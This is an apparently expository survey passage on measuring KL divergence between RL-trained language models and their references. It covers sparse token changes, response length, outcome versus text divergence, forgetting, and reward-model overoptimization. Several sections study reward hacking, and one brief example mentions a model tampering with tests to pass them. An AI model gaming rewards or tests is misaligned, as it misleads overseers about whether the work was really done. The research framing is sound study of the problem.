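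The team gave each trained model AIME problems to answer, then compared the two models' next-token distributions at every position of those answers. They chose Jensen–Shannon divergence because it is symmetric, has an upper limit and can handle zero probabilities. Handling zeros mattered because they truncated the distributions at a top-p of 0.7, and because memory limits often prevent researchers from retrieving the full distribution.

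The divergence was near zero at more than 83% of positions for DAPO and more than 98% for SimpleRL. Truncation at 0.7 could have produced some of those zeros by hiding changes in confident predictions, but the pattern persisted when the team estimated the full distributions. Average divergence was highest near the start of a response and rose slightly again near the end. During a DAPO run on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the largest divergences grew faster than the rest, so the change became more concentrated.

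Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) changed far more positions. The team trained Qwen2.5-32B on 42,000 examples from a dataset of DeepSeek-R1's reasoning and found larger divergences throughout the response. This fits Shenfeld and colleagues' finding that SFT moves a model further than reinforcement learning. However, part of the difference may come from DeepSeek-R1's style rather than the training method.

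To find out whether the few large changes matter, the team mixed the two models' outputs. In one experiment the base model wrote the response, but wherever the divergence passed a threshold, the trained model chose the token. In the reverse experiment, the trained model wrote and the base model chose those tokens. The percentages of tokens below exclude swaps where both models picked the same token:

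| Test and trained model | Base accuracy, then with trained model's tokens | Tokens changed | Trained accuracy, then with base model's tokens | Tokens changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024, SimpleRL | 8.2% → over 25% | 3.9% (38) | 25.5% → under 8.3% | 5.0% (29) |
| AIME 2024, DAPO | 8.2% → over 44% | 7.8% (280) | 44.8% → under 8.5% | 10.1% (173) |
| AIME 2025, SimpleRL | 5.3% → over 14% | 1.5% (13) | 12.7% → under 4% | 4.7% (31) |
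| AIME 2025, DAPO | 5.0% → over 33% | 6.5% (230) | 32.0% → under 4.5% | 9.9% (181) |

Swapping a small share of tokens was enough to gain or lose the whole benefit of training. Accuracy changed gradually as the number of swaps increased, so no single token was decisive. Most of the base model's substitutes looked reasonable to a human reader but still led to wrong solutions.

Swapping tokens where the models agree would change almost nothing, so we would expect the effect to come from positions where they disagree. The experiment also shows that there are very few of these positions, and that the many small differences elsewhere contribute little to accuracy. Those small differences can still contribute to the KL when summed over a long response.

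### Rare tokens and rare changes

Training makes large changes at few positions, but the tokens that gain probability there need not have been rare under the reference. *Sparse but Critical* reports that at positions with a Jensen–Shannon divergence above 0.1, DAPO's top choice had a base probability below 0.01 in only about 5% of cases, and SimpleRL's almost never did. More than 80% of DAPO's top choices and 90% of SimpleRL's were already among the base model's three most likely tokens, so reinforcement learning had mostly reordered plausible options.

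Reordering can produce a large KL on its own. If training raises a token's probability from 0.2 to 0.8 and scales the others down by the same factor, reverse KL is 0.83 nats, which is more than in the first column of the opening table. This figure is also reliable, because the reference's probability of 0.2 is well above its poorly estimated tail.

The 5% figure probably understates how often training promotes rare tokens, because it counts only top choices at positions that pass the threshold. The opening example would not count, because its Jensen–Shannon divergence is 0.036. A token whose probability starts near zero has to reach about 26% before the divergence exceeds 0.1.

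### Noise or decisions

Some developers treat very improbable tokens as noise. *ZAYA1-8B Technical Report* (2026) describes gibberish tokens that appeared in the model's reasoning. At those positions, the three most likely tokens typically had a combined probability of about 70%, but much of the rest was spread over a long tail. For example, 30,000 tokens with a probability of one in 100,000 each add up to 30%. If a response containing gibberish still reached the right answer, the reward could reinforce the gibberish too. To prevent this, the report suggests min-p sampling, which removes tokens whose probability is below a set fraction of the most likely token's. Like top-p, min-p sets some probabilities to zero, which can make KL infinite.

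Other evidence suggests that much of the learning happens on improbable tokens. *On the Direction of RLVR Updates for LLM Reasoning* (2026) found that these tokens supplied most of the gradient in a DAPO training step, although the policy seldom sampled them. The gradient for a sampled token is proportional to one minus its probability, so it is 99 times as large for a token with a probability of 1% as for one with a probability of 99%. Excluding low-probability tokens from training worsened the model's performance.

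*Right Answer, Wrong Tokens* (2026) summarizes findings that rare tokens keep alternative lines of reasoning available, but that their large gradients can overwhelm the updates to common tokens. The most destabilizing are improbable tokens at positions where the model is otherwise confident. *Low-probability Tokens Sustain Exploration in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Reward* tries to separate the useful tokens from the noise with a min-p filter. In one response, the filter kept words such as "Wait" and "Then", which can open a new line of reasoning, and removed mostly irrelevant words.

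These studies concern tokens that are rare under the policy during training, which may not be rare under the reference. They show that a token's low probability is not enough to tell whether it is noise or a useful choice. The token-swapping experiment is stronger evidence that large changes matter, but most of those changes involved tokens that were already plausible, so it doesn't settle whether promoting truly rare tokens matters. The team also tried giving more weight in training to tokens whose distributions were changing most, and then to those changing least. Average accuracy rose from 42.5% to 45.1% and 44.9% respectively, so this test doesn't support one reading over the other.

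Limiting extreme values can make sense in a training objective, where one huge gradient can do damage, but in a measurement it discards information. If a researcher treated every reference probability below 0.0001 as 0.0001, both columns of the opening table would show a reverse KL of about 0.60 nats. The result would no longer depend on the unreliable tail, but readers also couldn't tell from it that training had promoted an extremely improbable token. It is better to publish the KL with and without this floor, along with the share of the total that comes from tokens below it. If a few tokens account for most of the KL, a researcher can read them in context to check whether they are formatting markers, gibberish or choices that change the outcome.

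## How the length of generated text affects the measurement

The KL between two language models' responses adds up differences at every token. A long response can therefore have a large KL even if training barely changed the probabilities at any one position. Researchers may report the total or an average per token, and the two can rank models differently by how far they moved.

### Adding up the tokens

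The log-ratio of a response is the sum of its tokens' log-ratios. At any point in the text, averaging the next token's log-ratio over the trained policy's choices gives the KL between the two next-token distributions. Averaging over the text that the policy might have written so far, and adding up the positions, gives the chain rule:

KL(trained || reference) = E_trained[Σ KL(trained next token || reference next token)]

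The sum runs over every position in the response. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (Skobelev, Fithian and Han, 2026) makes explicit that this includes the token that ends the text.

Suppose a response is either "A" alone or "B" followed by either "C" or "D". The reference model gives each option a 50% probability at both choices. The trained policy generates "B" 20% of the time and then follows it with "C" 90% of the time.

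| | KL at the first token | KL after B | Chance of B | Sequence KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse, KL(trained \|\| reference) | 0.193 | 0.368 | 0.2 | 0.266 |
| Forward, KL(reference \|\| trained) | 0.223 | 0.511 | 0.5 | 0.479 |

The text must be sampled from the first distribution in the KL divergence. Summing the reverse next-token KLs along the reference model's text gives 0.377 nats, which is neither the forward nor the reverse divergence. *Features as Rewards* (2026) avoids this mistake by measuring KL(base || trained) on the base model's responses and KL(trained || base) on the trained model's responses.

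### The total and the average per token

Suppose one model writes 200-token answers that differ from its reference by 0.02 nats per token, and another writes 20,000 tokens of reasoning at 0.001 nats per token. Their sequence KLs are 4 and 20 nats, so the second model moved five times as far in total, even though the first moved twenty times as far per token.

Only the total KL can be read as the strictness of a filter on responses. Four nats is as strict as keeping the best 1 in 55 responses, and 20 nats is as strict as keeping 1 in 485 million. The total also limits how common a rare behaviour can become. With 4 nats, a one-in-a-million behaviour can rise to about 34%, and with 20 nats it can become certain, even though the average is only 0.001 nats per token.

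*The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* (2026) shows that, under certain assumptions about the model, the best policy with a KL(trained || reference) of δ nats per token behaves like best-of-n sampling with n = exp(length × δ) when the text is long. At 0.02 nats per token, n is about 55 draws for 200 tokens and about 2 × 10¹⁷ for 2,000. The same average KL per token therefore represents much more selection in a longer response.

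A theoretical result on imitation also supports using the total. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (2024) studies a learner that minimizes its log loss summed over all the steps of an expert's demonstrations. The paper proves an upper bound on the distance between the learner's and the expert's distributions over whole sequences of actions. The bound depends on the number of demonstrations and candidate policies but not on the length of the sequences.

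The per-token average is better than the total for comparing how much a model's writing changed on different tasks. If training shifts a model's style by 0.01 nats per token on every task, the total is 1 nat for a 100-token summary and 100 nats for a 10,000-token proof. The average is 0.01 nats per token for both, which matches the equal change in style.

Length also affects how strongly a penalty acts. *Distill Where the Student Goes* (2026) points out that a penalty summed over tokens with weight β has an effective weight of β times the response length, which can favour short outputs. With β at 0.01 and a difference of 0.02 nats per token, the penalty is 0.04 for a 200-token response and 4 for a 20,000-token one. A β tuned on short answers would therefore be far too strong for long reasoning. Averaging the penalty over tokens removes this dependence on length.

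A weakness of averaging per token is that the result depends on the tokenizer. If one model family splits a text into 1,000 tokens and another splits it into 1,250, the same total gives an average 25% higher for the first family.

A limit on each token's KL doesn't keep the total small either. *Sparse but Critical* analyzes a simplified version of its token-swapping experiment, which swaps tokens wherever the next-token KL exceeds a threshold. It proves that the mixed text's KL from the model supplying the swapped tokens is at most the threshold times the expected number of unswapped tokens. With a threshold of 0.01 nats and an expected 10,000 unswapped tokens, the bound is 100 nats.

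### Averaging over responses or over tokens

There are two ways to calculate an average per token. A researcher can average within each response and then across responses, or can pool all the tokens. Suppose a model writes two responses:

| Response | Tokens | KL per token | Total KL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 100 | 0.05 | 5.0 |
| Long | 1,900 | 0.005 | 9.5 |

Averaging the two per-token figures gives 0.0275 nats. Pooling the tokens gives 14.5/2,000, or 0.00725 nats, just over a quarter of that. Averaging gives each response equal weight, so a token in the short response counts 19 times as much as a token in the long one.

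Both methods are in use. *Features as Rewards* averages within each response first. *Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning* (Ba, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a version of GRPO that does the same with its training objective. Skobelev and colleagues divide the expected total by the expected length, which is equivalent to pooling.

Pooling lets readers recover the mean total per response. Here, 0.00725 times the average length of 1,000 tokens is 7.25 nats, the mean of 5 and 9.5. The same calculation with 0.0275 gives 27.5 nats, which is more than either response's total. It is best to publish the sequence KL and the average length, since readers can calculate the pooled average from them.

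### When training changes the length

Training can change the length of responses, and therefore the number of positions in the measurement. A large change in length sometimes adds little to the KL divergence. Suppose a reference ends its text with probability 1/200 after every token, and training lowers that to 1/400 without changing the relative probabilities of the other tokens. Responses become twice as long on average, but KL(trained || reference) over the whole response is only 0.31 nats.

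Real models usually have a clearer idea of where an answer ends. Suppose a trained policy writes a 200-token answer that is 4 nats from the reference's. At that point, the reference would stop with 99% probability. Further training makes the policy always add a 200-token recap, which differs from the reference by just 0.001 nats per token:

| | Total KL | Average per token |
|---|---|---|
| Answer alone | 4.0 | 0.020 |
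| Answer and recap | 8.8 | 0.022 |
| Answer and recap, leaving out the decision to continue | 4.2 | 0.0105 |

Continuing past the natural end of a text adds ln 100, or 4.6 nats, to the divergence at a single position. If the software leaves out the end-of-text token's probability, the policy appears to have moved closer to the reference per token, even though it has learned to continue past the natural end.

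Shortening a response can raise its average divergence per token. *Sparse but Critical* found the largest differences near the start of responses. If the first 100 tokens average 0.05 nats and later ones average 0.002, a 1,000-token response totals 6.8 nats and averages 0.0068 per token. Cutting it to 200 tokens lowers the total to 5.2 but raises the average to 0.026, not counting any divergence from stopping early. Software that cuts off responses at a maximum length has the same effect.

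Some training shortens responses on purpose. *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* (2026) describes a reward that compares the length of each correct response with the average length of correct responses to the same prompt. At full strength, a correct response receives 0.5 if its length is average, 0.27 if it is one standard deviation longer, and 0.73 if it is one standard deviation shorter.

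Length can also change by accident. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?* (2026) trained models on rewards computed from their own outputs, such as their confidence. Responses often collapsed to a very short length, and in one run they grew to the maximum. A KL penalty usually delayed the collapse but didn't prevent it. In the run that had reached the maximum length, the penalty led to short responses instead.

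Pressure on length can change wording throughout a response. In *Why is AI-generated language so hard to understand?* (2026), a length penalty led models to prefer the shorter of two equivalent grammatical constructions. A KL penalty slowed the growth of this preference but did not stop it, and the preference spread to similar constructions that were not in the training data. A researcher can separate changes in wording from changes in length by plotting the average next-token KL at each position, along with the share of responses that reach that position.

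### Whether longer responses have a higher KL

In *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024), Park, Rafailov and colleagues tested whether length is a proxy for KL. They trained the 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model with DPO on a dataset of conversations and a dataset of summaries. They varied the strength of the KL penalty and, in some runs, added a separate penalty on length.

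Ordinary DPO made responses about twice as long as those in the training data, although the responses people preferred were only 5% to 8% longer than the ones they rejected. Weaker KL penalties gave longer responses. When a length penalty was added, runs with a weak KL penalty had a significantly higher KL than runs with a strong KL penalty and the same average length. Park and colleagues found only a weak correlation between length and KL across runs, and concluded that length accounts for only part of the divergence.

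One comparison shows that length still matters. After two passes through the conversation data, the run with a length penalty produced responses almost half as long as the ordinary run's, and its KL was less than 40% of the ordinary run's. If the KL is a total over the response, halving the length would by itself leave about 50%, so the KL per token must also have fallen, by roughly a fifth or more.

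Length had a clearer effect on individual responses. Park and colleagues found that length explained 30% to 46% of the variance in DPO's implicit reward, which is β times the log-ratio of a response, on the trained policies' own responses. The average of those log-ratios is KL(trained || reference), so within a single model, length explains a substantial part of the variation in how much each response contributes to the KL, even though average length is a poor guide to which run moved further. The experiment used a small model and short responses, so the correlation could differ for reasoning that runs to thousands of tokens.

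In *Eliminating Biased Length Reliance of Direct Preference Optimization via Down-Sampled KL Divergence*, Lu, Li and colleagues (2024) argue that summing log-ratios over tokens is a cause of DPO's long responses. Suppose training has raised every token's log-ratio by 0.01 in both the preferred and the rejected response. If the preferred response has 500 tokens and the rejected one has 100, their totals rise by 5 and 1. The difference of 4 counts in favour of the preferred response, even though the change per token is the same in both.

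Averaging over tokens would remove this difference, but Lu and colleagues think it also erases useful variation between tokens. They draw the same number of tokens at random from each response, add up the log-ratios of those tokens, and report gains of 5% to 12% over DPO. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), summing over all tokens is still more common in production, and averaging can make models worse at following instructions.

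### Differences in text and differences in outcomes

Many people care less about a model's reasoning than about its final answer or action. The chain rule also separates these. If a response consists of reasoning and an answer, then

KL(full text) = KL(answers) + average KL(reasoning, given the answer)

The last term can't be negative, so the divergence over answers can't exceed the divergence over the full text. This is a case of the data-processing inequality, which holds for anything a researcher can compute from the text, such as whether a program passes its tests. *Unveiling the Statistical Foundations of Chain-of-Thought Prompting Methods* (2024) applies it to step-by-step reasoning, where the KL over all the steps is at least as large as the KL over the last step alone.

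The model with 20,000 tokens of reasoning could therefore be 20 nats from its reference and still give every answer exactly as often. All 20 nats would come from the way it reasons. Equally, a change in outcomes sets a minimum for the text. *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) uses accuracy in this way. If training raises accuracy on a problem from 20% to 80%, KL(trained || reference) over the text is at least

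0.8 · ln(0.8/0.2) + 0.2 · ln(0.2/0.8) = 0.83 nats

If the measured total is 20 nats, the other 19.17 come from differences among the correct responses and among the incorrect ones. Ba and colleagues measure divergence between success rates because two policies may differ only in which wrong answers they give. They also use a standard inequality that limits the change in the success rate to the square root of half the KL. An outcome KL of 0.02 nats limits the change to 10 percentage points, whereas a text KL of 20 nats sets no useful limit.

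Conversely, a large change in outcomes can add little to the text KL. In *Don't Peek at the Answer*, Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied training without correct answers, in which a response earns a reward if its answer matches the majority answer among the model's own attempts. One model learned to answer "1" to nearly every question. Ye and colleagues argue that a KL penalty summed over tokens encourages this kind of collapse, because changing a short answer adds far less to the penalty than changing a long chain of reasoning. For example, always writing an answer that the reference would have given 5% of the time at that position adds about 3 nats, while a shift of 0.01 nats per token over 2,000 tokens of reasoning adds 20.

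Their remedy excludes the answer tokens from both the reward's gradient and the KL penalty, so that training has to raise the reward by changing the reasoning. It avoided the collapse and had a higher average score than majority voting on all three models they tested, for instance 35.2% versus 32.6% on Qwen3-1.7B-Base. But the method also changed the reward, so the results don't establish that the small KL penalty for changing answer tokens caused the collapse.

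Measuring only outcomes would miss changes in whether the model's answers follow from its reasoning. Suppose the reference's reasoning leads to the answer "1" on 5% of attempts, and when it leads to a different answer, the reference writes "1" only once in a million times. A trained policy keeps the same reasoning but always answers "1". KL(trained || reference) is 3.0 nats over the answers alone and 13.1 nats over the full text. The extra 10.1 nats come from answers that contradict the reasoning before them. That change matters to anyone who reads the reasoning to check on the model.

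The result also depends on which outcomes the researcher distinguishes. If the only categories are "tests pass" and "tests fail", a model that fixes a program and a model that tampers with the tests look the same. This matters more if, as one view holds, keeping a model close to a reference constrains its wording more than its plans.

Outcome divergences are also harder to estimate. A researcher can compute the exact probability a model gives to a particular text, but the probability of an answer is a sum over every chain of reasoning that could lead to it. In practice, the researcher has to sample responses and count how often the answer appears. If an action never appears in 10,000 responses from the reference model, its true rate is probably below 3 in 10,000, but it could be as low as zero. It makes sense to use outcome KL for common answers and actions, and to keep text KL for changes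 that the outcome categories miss.

### Guarantees for long text

Mathematical guarantees based on per-token differences weaken quickly as text gets longer. *Trust Region Masking for Long-Horizon LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2025) studies the small mismatch between the copy of a model that generates training responses and the copy that developers are updating. Developers use these responses to predict how an update will change the average reward, and the guarantees limit the error of that prediction. The baseline is the generating copy, which changes throughout training, and the divergence is KL(generating copy || updated copy).

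In the traditional bound, the error grows with the square of the length, because a shift at one token changes the context for every later token. Li and colleagues derive bounds that grow more slowly. The table gives their values for responses of 4,096 tokens, if no next-token KL exceeds 0.0001 nats and the sequence KL is 0.01:

| Bound | Growth with length T | Largest possible error |
|---|---|---|
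| Traditional | T² | 1,677 |
| Using the KL of the text so far | T^1.5 | 35.0 |
| Using the sequence KL | T | 8.2 |

The reward in this setting lies between 0 and 1, so even an error bound of 8.2 is uninformative. Adding information about total variation lowers the bound to 4.1, which is still above 1. With the same sequence KL, the third bound falls below 1 only if the largest next-token KL is under about 0.0000015 nats. These bounds describe the worst case, and the actual errors may be much smaller.

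Li and colleagues also prove that a small sequence KL places no limit on the largest next-token KL. For example, if two models differ in only one context, where their next-token KL is 1 nat, and that context comes up once in 10,000 responses, the sequence KL is 0.0001 nats. Li and colleagues therefore discard any training response in which a single token's KL exceeds a threshold, instead of relying on an average.

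Skobelev and colleagues prove a different limit, on how much a model's variety can differ from that of the people or models it imitates. They measure variety by how similar two independent responses to the same prompt are, on a scale from 0 to 1. The model's average similarity differs from the target's by at most

√(average length × KL(target || model) per token)

This is informative only if the sequence KL is below 1 nat, which means responses shorter than 1,000 tokens at 0.001 nats per token, or shorter than 50 at 0.02. Skobelev and colleagues acknowledge that the limit is uninformative for their own experiment with computer programs, which can be hundreds of tokens long. Fine-tuning on human solutions still moved the variety of all four models' programs closer to that of the human ones, so a bound too loose to help doesn't imply that variety has changed.

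### How a KL penalty treats long reasoning

The usual token-level KL penalty leaves out each token's effect on later divergence, which matters more in long responses. Suppose a model's first token determines whether it gives a short answer or writes 1,000 tokens of reasoning, and the reasoning differs from the reference by 0.02 nats per token. The reasoning then adds 20 nats of divergence. The correct gradient of the sequence KL also counts those 20 nats towards the first token, which makes the model less likely to start reasoning. The token-level penalty only moves the model's probabilities for each reasoning token towards the reference's.

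Tang and Munos point out another problem with K3's forward-KL gradient (they call forward KL "reverse KL"). Training computes this gradient on text sampled from the trained policy, but forward KL over whole responses requires text sampled from the reference. The penalty therefore doesn't follow the gradient of either forward or reverse KL over whole responses.

They ran two experiments to test how much these errors matter. In the first, they trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on mathematics while it stayed close to its reference. Training with the K3 loss and with a correct token-level gradient for reverse KL produced similar rewards at the same KL(trained || reference). In the second, they trained the 8-billion-parameter model to imitate a 70-billion-parameter one by minimizing KL(small model || large model). These two models differed much more than the trained model and its reference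 did in the first experiment. The K3 loss reduced the KL only slightly, while the correct token-level gradient reduced it steadily. The full sequence gradient reduced it faster, especially with techniques to lower its variance, which grows with response length.

That variance is one reason developers keep using simpler penalties. *Minimally Invasive Steering of Language Models* (2026), which adjusts a model's outputs without retraining it, replaces the sequence KL with an easier approximation because the full gradient is too noisy. A more accurate KL gradient also doesn't guarantee a better model, as the whole-response penalty's low score in *EMA Policy Gradient* suggests. Tang and Munos's second experiment measured how quickly the gradients reduced KL, not how many questions the model answered correctly.

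## Whether measured divergence predicts reward hacking and forgetting

A divergence is more useful as a measure of training pressure if it predicts harm. Researchers have tested whether it predicts reward hacking and forgetting, in which training on a new task makes a model worse at old ones. KL predicts both fairly well among models trained in similar ways, but much less well across different methods and tasks.

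### Reward hacking under best-of-n and reinforcement learning

Most work on this question builds on an experiment with GPT-3 models by Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Collecting enough human judgements would have cost too much, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people. Its score, the gold reward, stands for what people want. They used this model to label 100,000 pairs of responses, then trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90% of those labels. The smaller models supplied the proxy reward, the imperfect score used as the target for optimization.

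The starting policy had 1.2 billion parameters and had already been through SFT on human demonstrations. Gao and colleagues optimized it against the proxy with best-of-n or with RL, mostly without a KL penalty, and measured KL(trained || SFT). As KL grew, the gold reward rose and then fell, while the proxy reward kept climbing. With d as the square root of the KL, these formulas fit the change in gold reward:

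- best-of-n: d · (a − b · d)
- RL: d · (a − b · log d)

The constants a and b are fitted to the data. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using results for up to 1,000 draws (about 6 nats), and it then correctly predicted results for up to 60,000 draws (about 10 nats).

Setting the slope to zero puts the peak gold reward at d = a/(2b) for best-of-n and at d = exp(a/b − 1) for RL. In the RL runs, a hardly depended on the size of the proxy reward model, but b fell as that model grew, so the gold reward peaked at a larger KL. The same KL can therefore be harmless with one reward model and harmful with another. The size of the policy mattered much less, and a policy with 6 billion parameters peaked at almost the same KL as the smaller one.

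RL needed a far larger KL than best-of-n to achieve the same improvement, and its gold reward also began to fall at a far larger KL. Gao and colleagues conclude that KL should not be used to compare the amount of optimization between methods. They note that some changes to a policy increase its KL without affecting the proxy or the gold reward, and that a small, well-aimed change can alter its behaviour substantially at a low KL.

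They suggest the proxy reward as an alternative measure. Plotting gold reward against proxy reward made the two methods look much more alike, although RL began with a larger gap between the two rewards and peaked at a higher gold reward. This measure is also limited, because proxy scores from different reward models are not on a common scale.

One result does support KL as a measure. When Gao and colleagues added KL penalties of different strengths to RL, the gold reward still depended only on the KL the policy had reached. The penalty raised the proxy reward at a given KL but not the gold reward, so it affected quality much like stopping the run early. They warn that this finding may be sensitive to the training settings.

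### Reward hacking without a separate reward model

The same pattern appears in DPO, even though it has no separate reward model to exploit. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024), Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts. They used DPO and two related methods, IPO and SLiC, each with seven penalty strengths. Instead of a gold reward, they measured how often GPT-4 preferred the model's summary to the one in the dataset.

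This win rate rose and then fell as KL(trained || SFT) increased. Gao and colleagues' RL formula fit the results with half the error of a quadratic curve in KL, though a quadratic curve in d fit about as well as the formula. With weak penalties, models often performed best after a quarter of the training data, then got worse as their KL kept growing.

KL was also more informative than the usual training statistics. For DPO and SLiC, a model's accuracy at telling preferred responses from rejected ones had little or no correlation with its win rate. For IPO, the correlation was weak and came entirely from differences in model size.

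But the KL at which quality began to fall differed between models. The 1-billion-parameter model reached much higher KLs under the same penalties and deteriorated almost immediately, while the largest model trained with IPO showed little or no overoptimization. Gao and colleagues had not found this effect of policy size. One possible reason for the difference is that a DPO model has to learn the preferences as well as write the responses, so a smaller policy is also a weaker implicit reward model.

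Rafailov and colleagues also tested the other direction. The reference had usually been trained on the preferred responses, so they treated those responses as approximate samples from it. The average log-ratio over these responses gives a rough estimate of KL(SFT || trained). The win rate again rose and then fell as this estimate increased. The general shape of the curve therefore gives no reason to prefer either direction of KL, at least in this experiment.

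### How much divergence the feedback can support

A reward model trained on more human comparisons should allow more optimization before quality stops improving. Gao and colleagues found that more data helped, but found no simple formula for the effect. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, derive one from a simplified model. Every possible response has a gold reward drawn independently from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, and a fraction p of all responses are relevant to any given prompt. The reference policy chooses among relevant responses without knowing their rewards. The trained policy can use M pairwise comparisons, and its KL(trained || reference) is at most K. Its average gain in gold reward is then at most

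σ · √(2 · min(K, log(1 + 2pM)))

The proof bounds the gain in two ways and takes the smaller result. A standard inequality shows that the gain is at most K/t + tσ²/2 for any positive t. This bound is smallest at t = √(2K)/σ, where it equals σ√(2K).

The other bound comes from the data. M comparisons can involve at most 2M different responses, of which about 2pM are relevant to the prompt. The data contain no information about other responses, so choosing one of them gains nothing on average. At best, the policy picks the response with the highest of about 2pM normally distributed rewards. The highest of N such rewards exceeds the mean by at most σ√(2 log N) on average, which gives the logarithm in the formula.

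For example, if p is 1%, then 300,000 comparisons support a KL of about 8.7 nats, and 600 support only 2.6. A KL above those values can't raise the limit on the gain. Nobody knows p for a real model, so the formula is more useful for predicting how the supported KL grows with the number of comparisons than for setting a KL limit. Once the dataset is large, doubling the number of comparisons adds about 0.7 nats.

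The bound also helps explain why best-of-n and RL differ. Best-of-16 has a KL of 1.84 nats, for which the largest possible gain is 1.92σ. The highest of 16 normally distributed rewards averages 1.77σ above the mean, so best-of-16 gets 92% of the largest possible gain when the proxy is perfect. If an RL policy has a much larger KL but no more gold reward, most of its extra movement did not raise that reward.

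The theory doesn't explain why gold reward falls. If the proxy is the best possible estimate given the comparisons, it predicts that the gain levels off as K increases but never declines. The decline that Gao and colleagues observed requires a proxy with systematic errors, such as one that keeps scoring longer answers higher after extra length has stopped helping.

Aouad and colleagues tested the formula with a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the gold standard. They trained proxy models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. For each proxy they found the highest gold reward that best-of-n could reach with up to 8,192 draws. They also tried reweighting the same responses to imitate the ideal result of RL with a KL penalty. The table gives R², the share of the variation that each formula explains, for four of these settings. "Noisy" means that the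 less-rewarded response sometimes won a comparison, as happens with human judges:

| Proxy and method | √(log M) | log M | √M | M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion, exact labels, best-of-n | 0.992 | 0.990 | 0.803 | 0.571 |
| 0.6 billion, noisy labels, best-of-n | 0.951 | 0.954 | 0.775 | 0.537 |
| 1.7 billion, noisy labels, best-of-n | 0.963 | 0.957 | 0.743 | 0.511 |
| 4 billion, exact labels, reweighting | 0.970 | 0.963 | 0.721 | 0.476 |

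The experiments clearly rule out growth in proportion to M or √M. They barely distinguish √(log M) from log M, because log M only rises from 6.4 to 12.6, and √(log M) is almost linear in log M over that range. For exact labels, statistical tests favoured √(log M) with the two larger proxies but not with the smallest. Aouad and colleagues increased M by adding prompts, each with 300 comparisons, so the results don't separate the effect of more feedback from the effect of more varied prompts.

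The experiments didn't involve training any policies, so they can't show whether an RL-trained policy follows the same law. The reference model was Qwen3-4B-Instruct, which had already been instruction-tuned.

### Forgetting and the divergence on a new task

The strongest claim that KL predicts forgetting comes from *RL's Razor*. Shenfeld and colleagues compared how far RL and SFT moved a language model, and also tested dozens of the trained models on six unrelated benchmarks, including general knowledge, instruction following and coding. As performance on the new task improved, RL left the benchmark scores almost unchanged, while SFT lowered them, most sharply when the new task was mathematics. The same contrast appeared when a robot-control model learned to pick up a can and was then tested on opening and closing drawers.

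To compare possible explanations, they needed many more runs than they could do with a language model, so they built a small task called ParityMNIST from images of handwritten digits. An answer is correct if it names any digit with the same parity as the image, so "2" is a correct answer for an 8. Many different output distributions are therefore perfectly accurate. They trained a small network on digits and pictures of clothing, fine-tuned it on the digits alone, and measured how much accuracy it lost on the clothing. They took about 500 measurements for each of five training methods.

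They then fitted a quadratic curve to forgetting against each possible predictor:

| Predictor | R² |
|---|---|
| Forward KL, KL(starting model \|\| trained) | 0.96 |
| Reverse KL, KL(trained \|\| starting model) | 0.93 |
| Total variation | 0.80 |
| Euclidean distance between the output distributions | 0.56 |
| Changes in internal activations | 0.52 to 0.55 |
| Changes in weights | 0.34 to 0.58 |

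Both directions of KL predicted forgetting far better than changes in the network's weights or activations. The results for RL and for SFT with two different sets of labels fell on a single curve. Forward KL predicted forgetting only slightly better than reverse KL, and this comparison comes from one toy task. For the language models, forward KL had an R² of 0.71. Shenfeld and colleagues attribute this fit, which is weaker than in the toy task, to noise in their estimates of KL and accuracy.

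They also tested the explanation by changing the SFT data. For each digit image, they calculated the perfectly accurate distribution closest to the starting model's and used it to generate SFT labels. Training on those labels caused less forgetting than RL did. Separately, SFT on the outputs of an RL-trained model matched RL's balance of learning and forgetting. Both results suggest that forgetting depends more on the distribution the model ends up with than on the algorithm that produced it.

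Their theorem uses reverse KL, while their empirical law uses forward KL. The theorem states that, under certain conditions, RL with a right-or-wrong reward converges to the perfectly accurate policy with the smallest KL(trained || starting model). The intervention can't show which direction matters, because both lead to the same labels. Among perfectly accurate policies, reverse KL is smallest for the starting model filtered to its correct answers. Forward KL is infinite for any perfectly accurate policy if the starting model sometimes errs, but the part of it that depends on the new policy is smallest at the same filtered distribution.

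The "base" for the language models was an instruction-tuned model, so the R² of 0.71 isn't evidence that distance from a pretrained base model predicts forgetting. Shenfeld and colleagues also acknowledge that they don't know why a larger shift on a new task damages old abilities.

### Why the better training objective depends on the number of modes

In *Retaining by Doing*, Chen, Razin and colleagues (2026) independently found that RL causes less forgetting than SFT. They trained instruction-tuned Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 8 billion parameters on instruction following, general knowledge and arithmetic puzzles. On the puzzles, SFT raised the accuracy of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct by 25.5 percentage points but lowered its average on other tasks by 36.4 points. RL raised its puzzle accuracy by 60.4 points and left its average on the other tasks essentially unchanged. Removing the KL penalty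 from RL made little difference, except for Llama models trained on instruction following.

This looked puzzling because we might expect RL to forget more than SFT. SFT minimizes the "mode-covering" KL(optimal || trained), while RL with a KL penalty minimizes the "mode-seeking" KL(trained || optimal).

Chen and colleagues investigated with a simulation. The optimal policy was a mixture of two bell curves, an "old" one for existing knowledge and a "new" one for the target task. The SFT objective received samples only from the new curve, while the RL objective used the policy's own samples. The table shows how much overlap with the old curve the policy lost by the time its overlap with the new one had grown by 0.9:

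| Shape of the trained policy | KL(optimal \|\| trained), as in SFT | KL(trained \|\| optimal), as in RL |
|---|---|---|
| One bell curve | 0.64 | 0.70 |
| Two bell curves | 0.12 | almost none |

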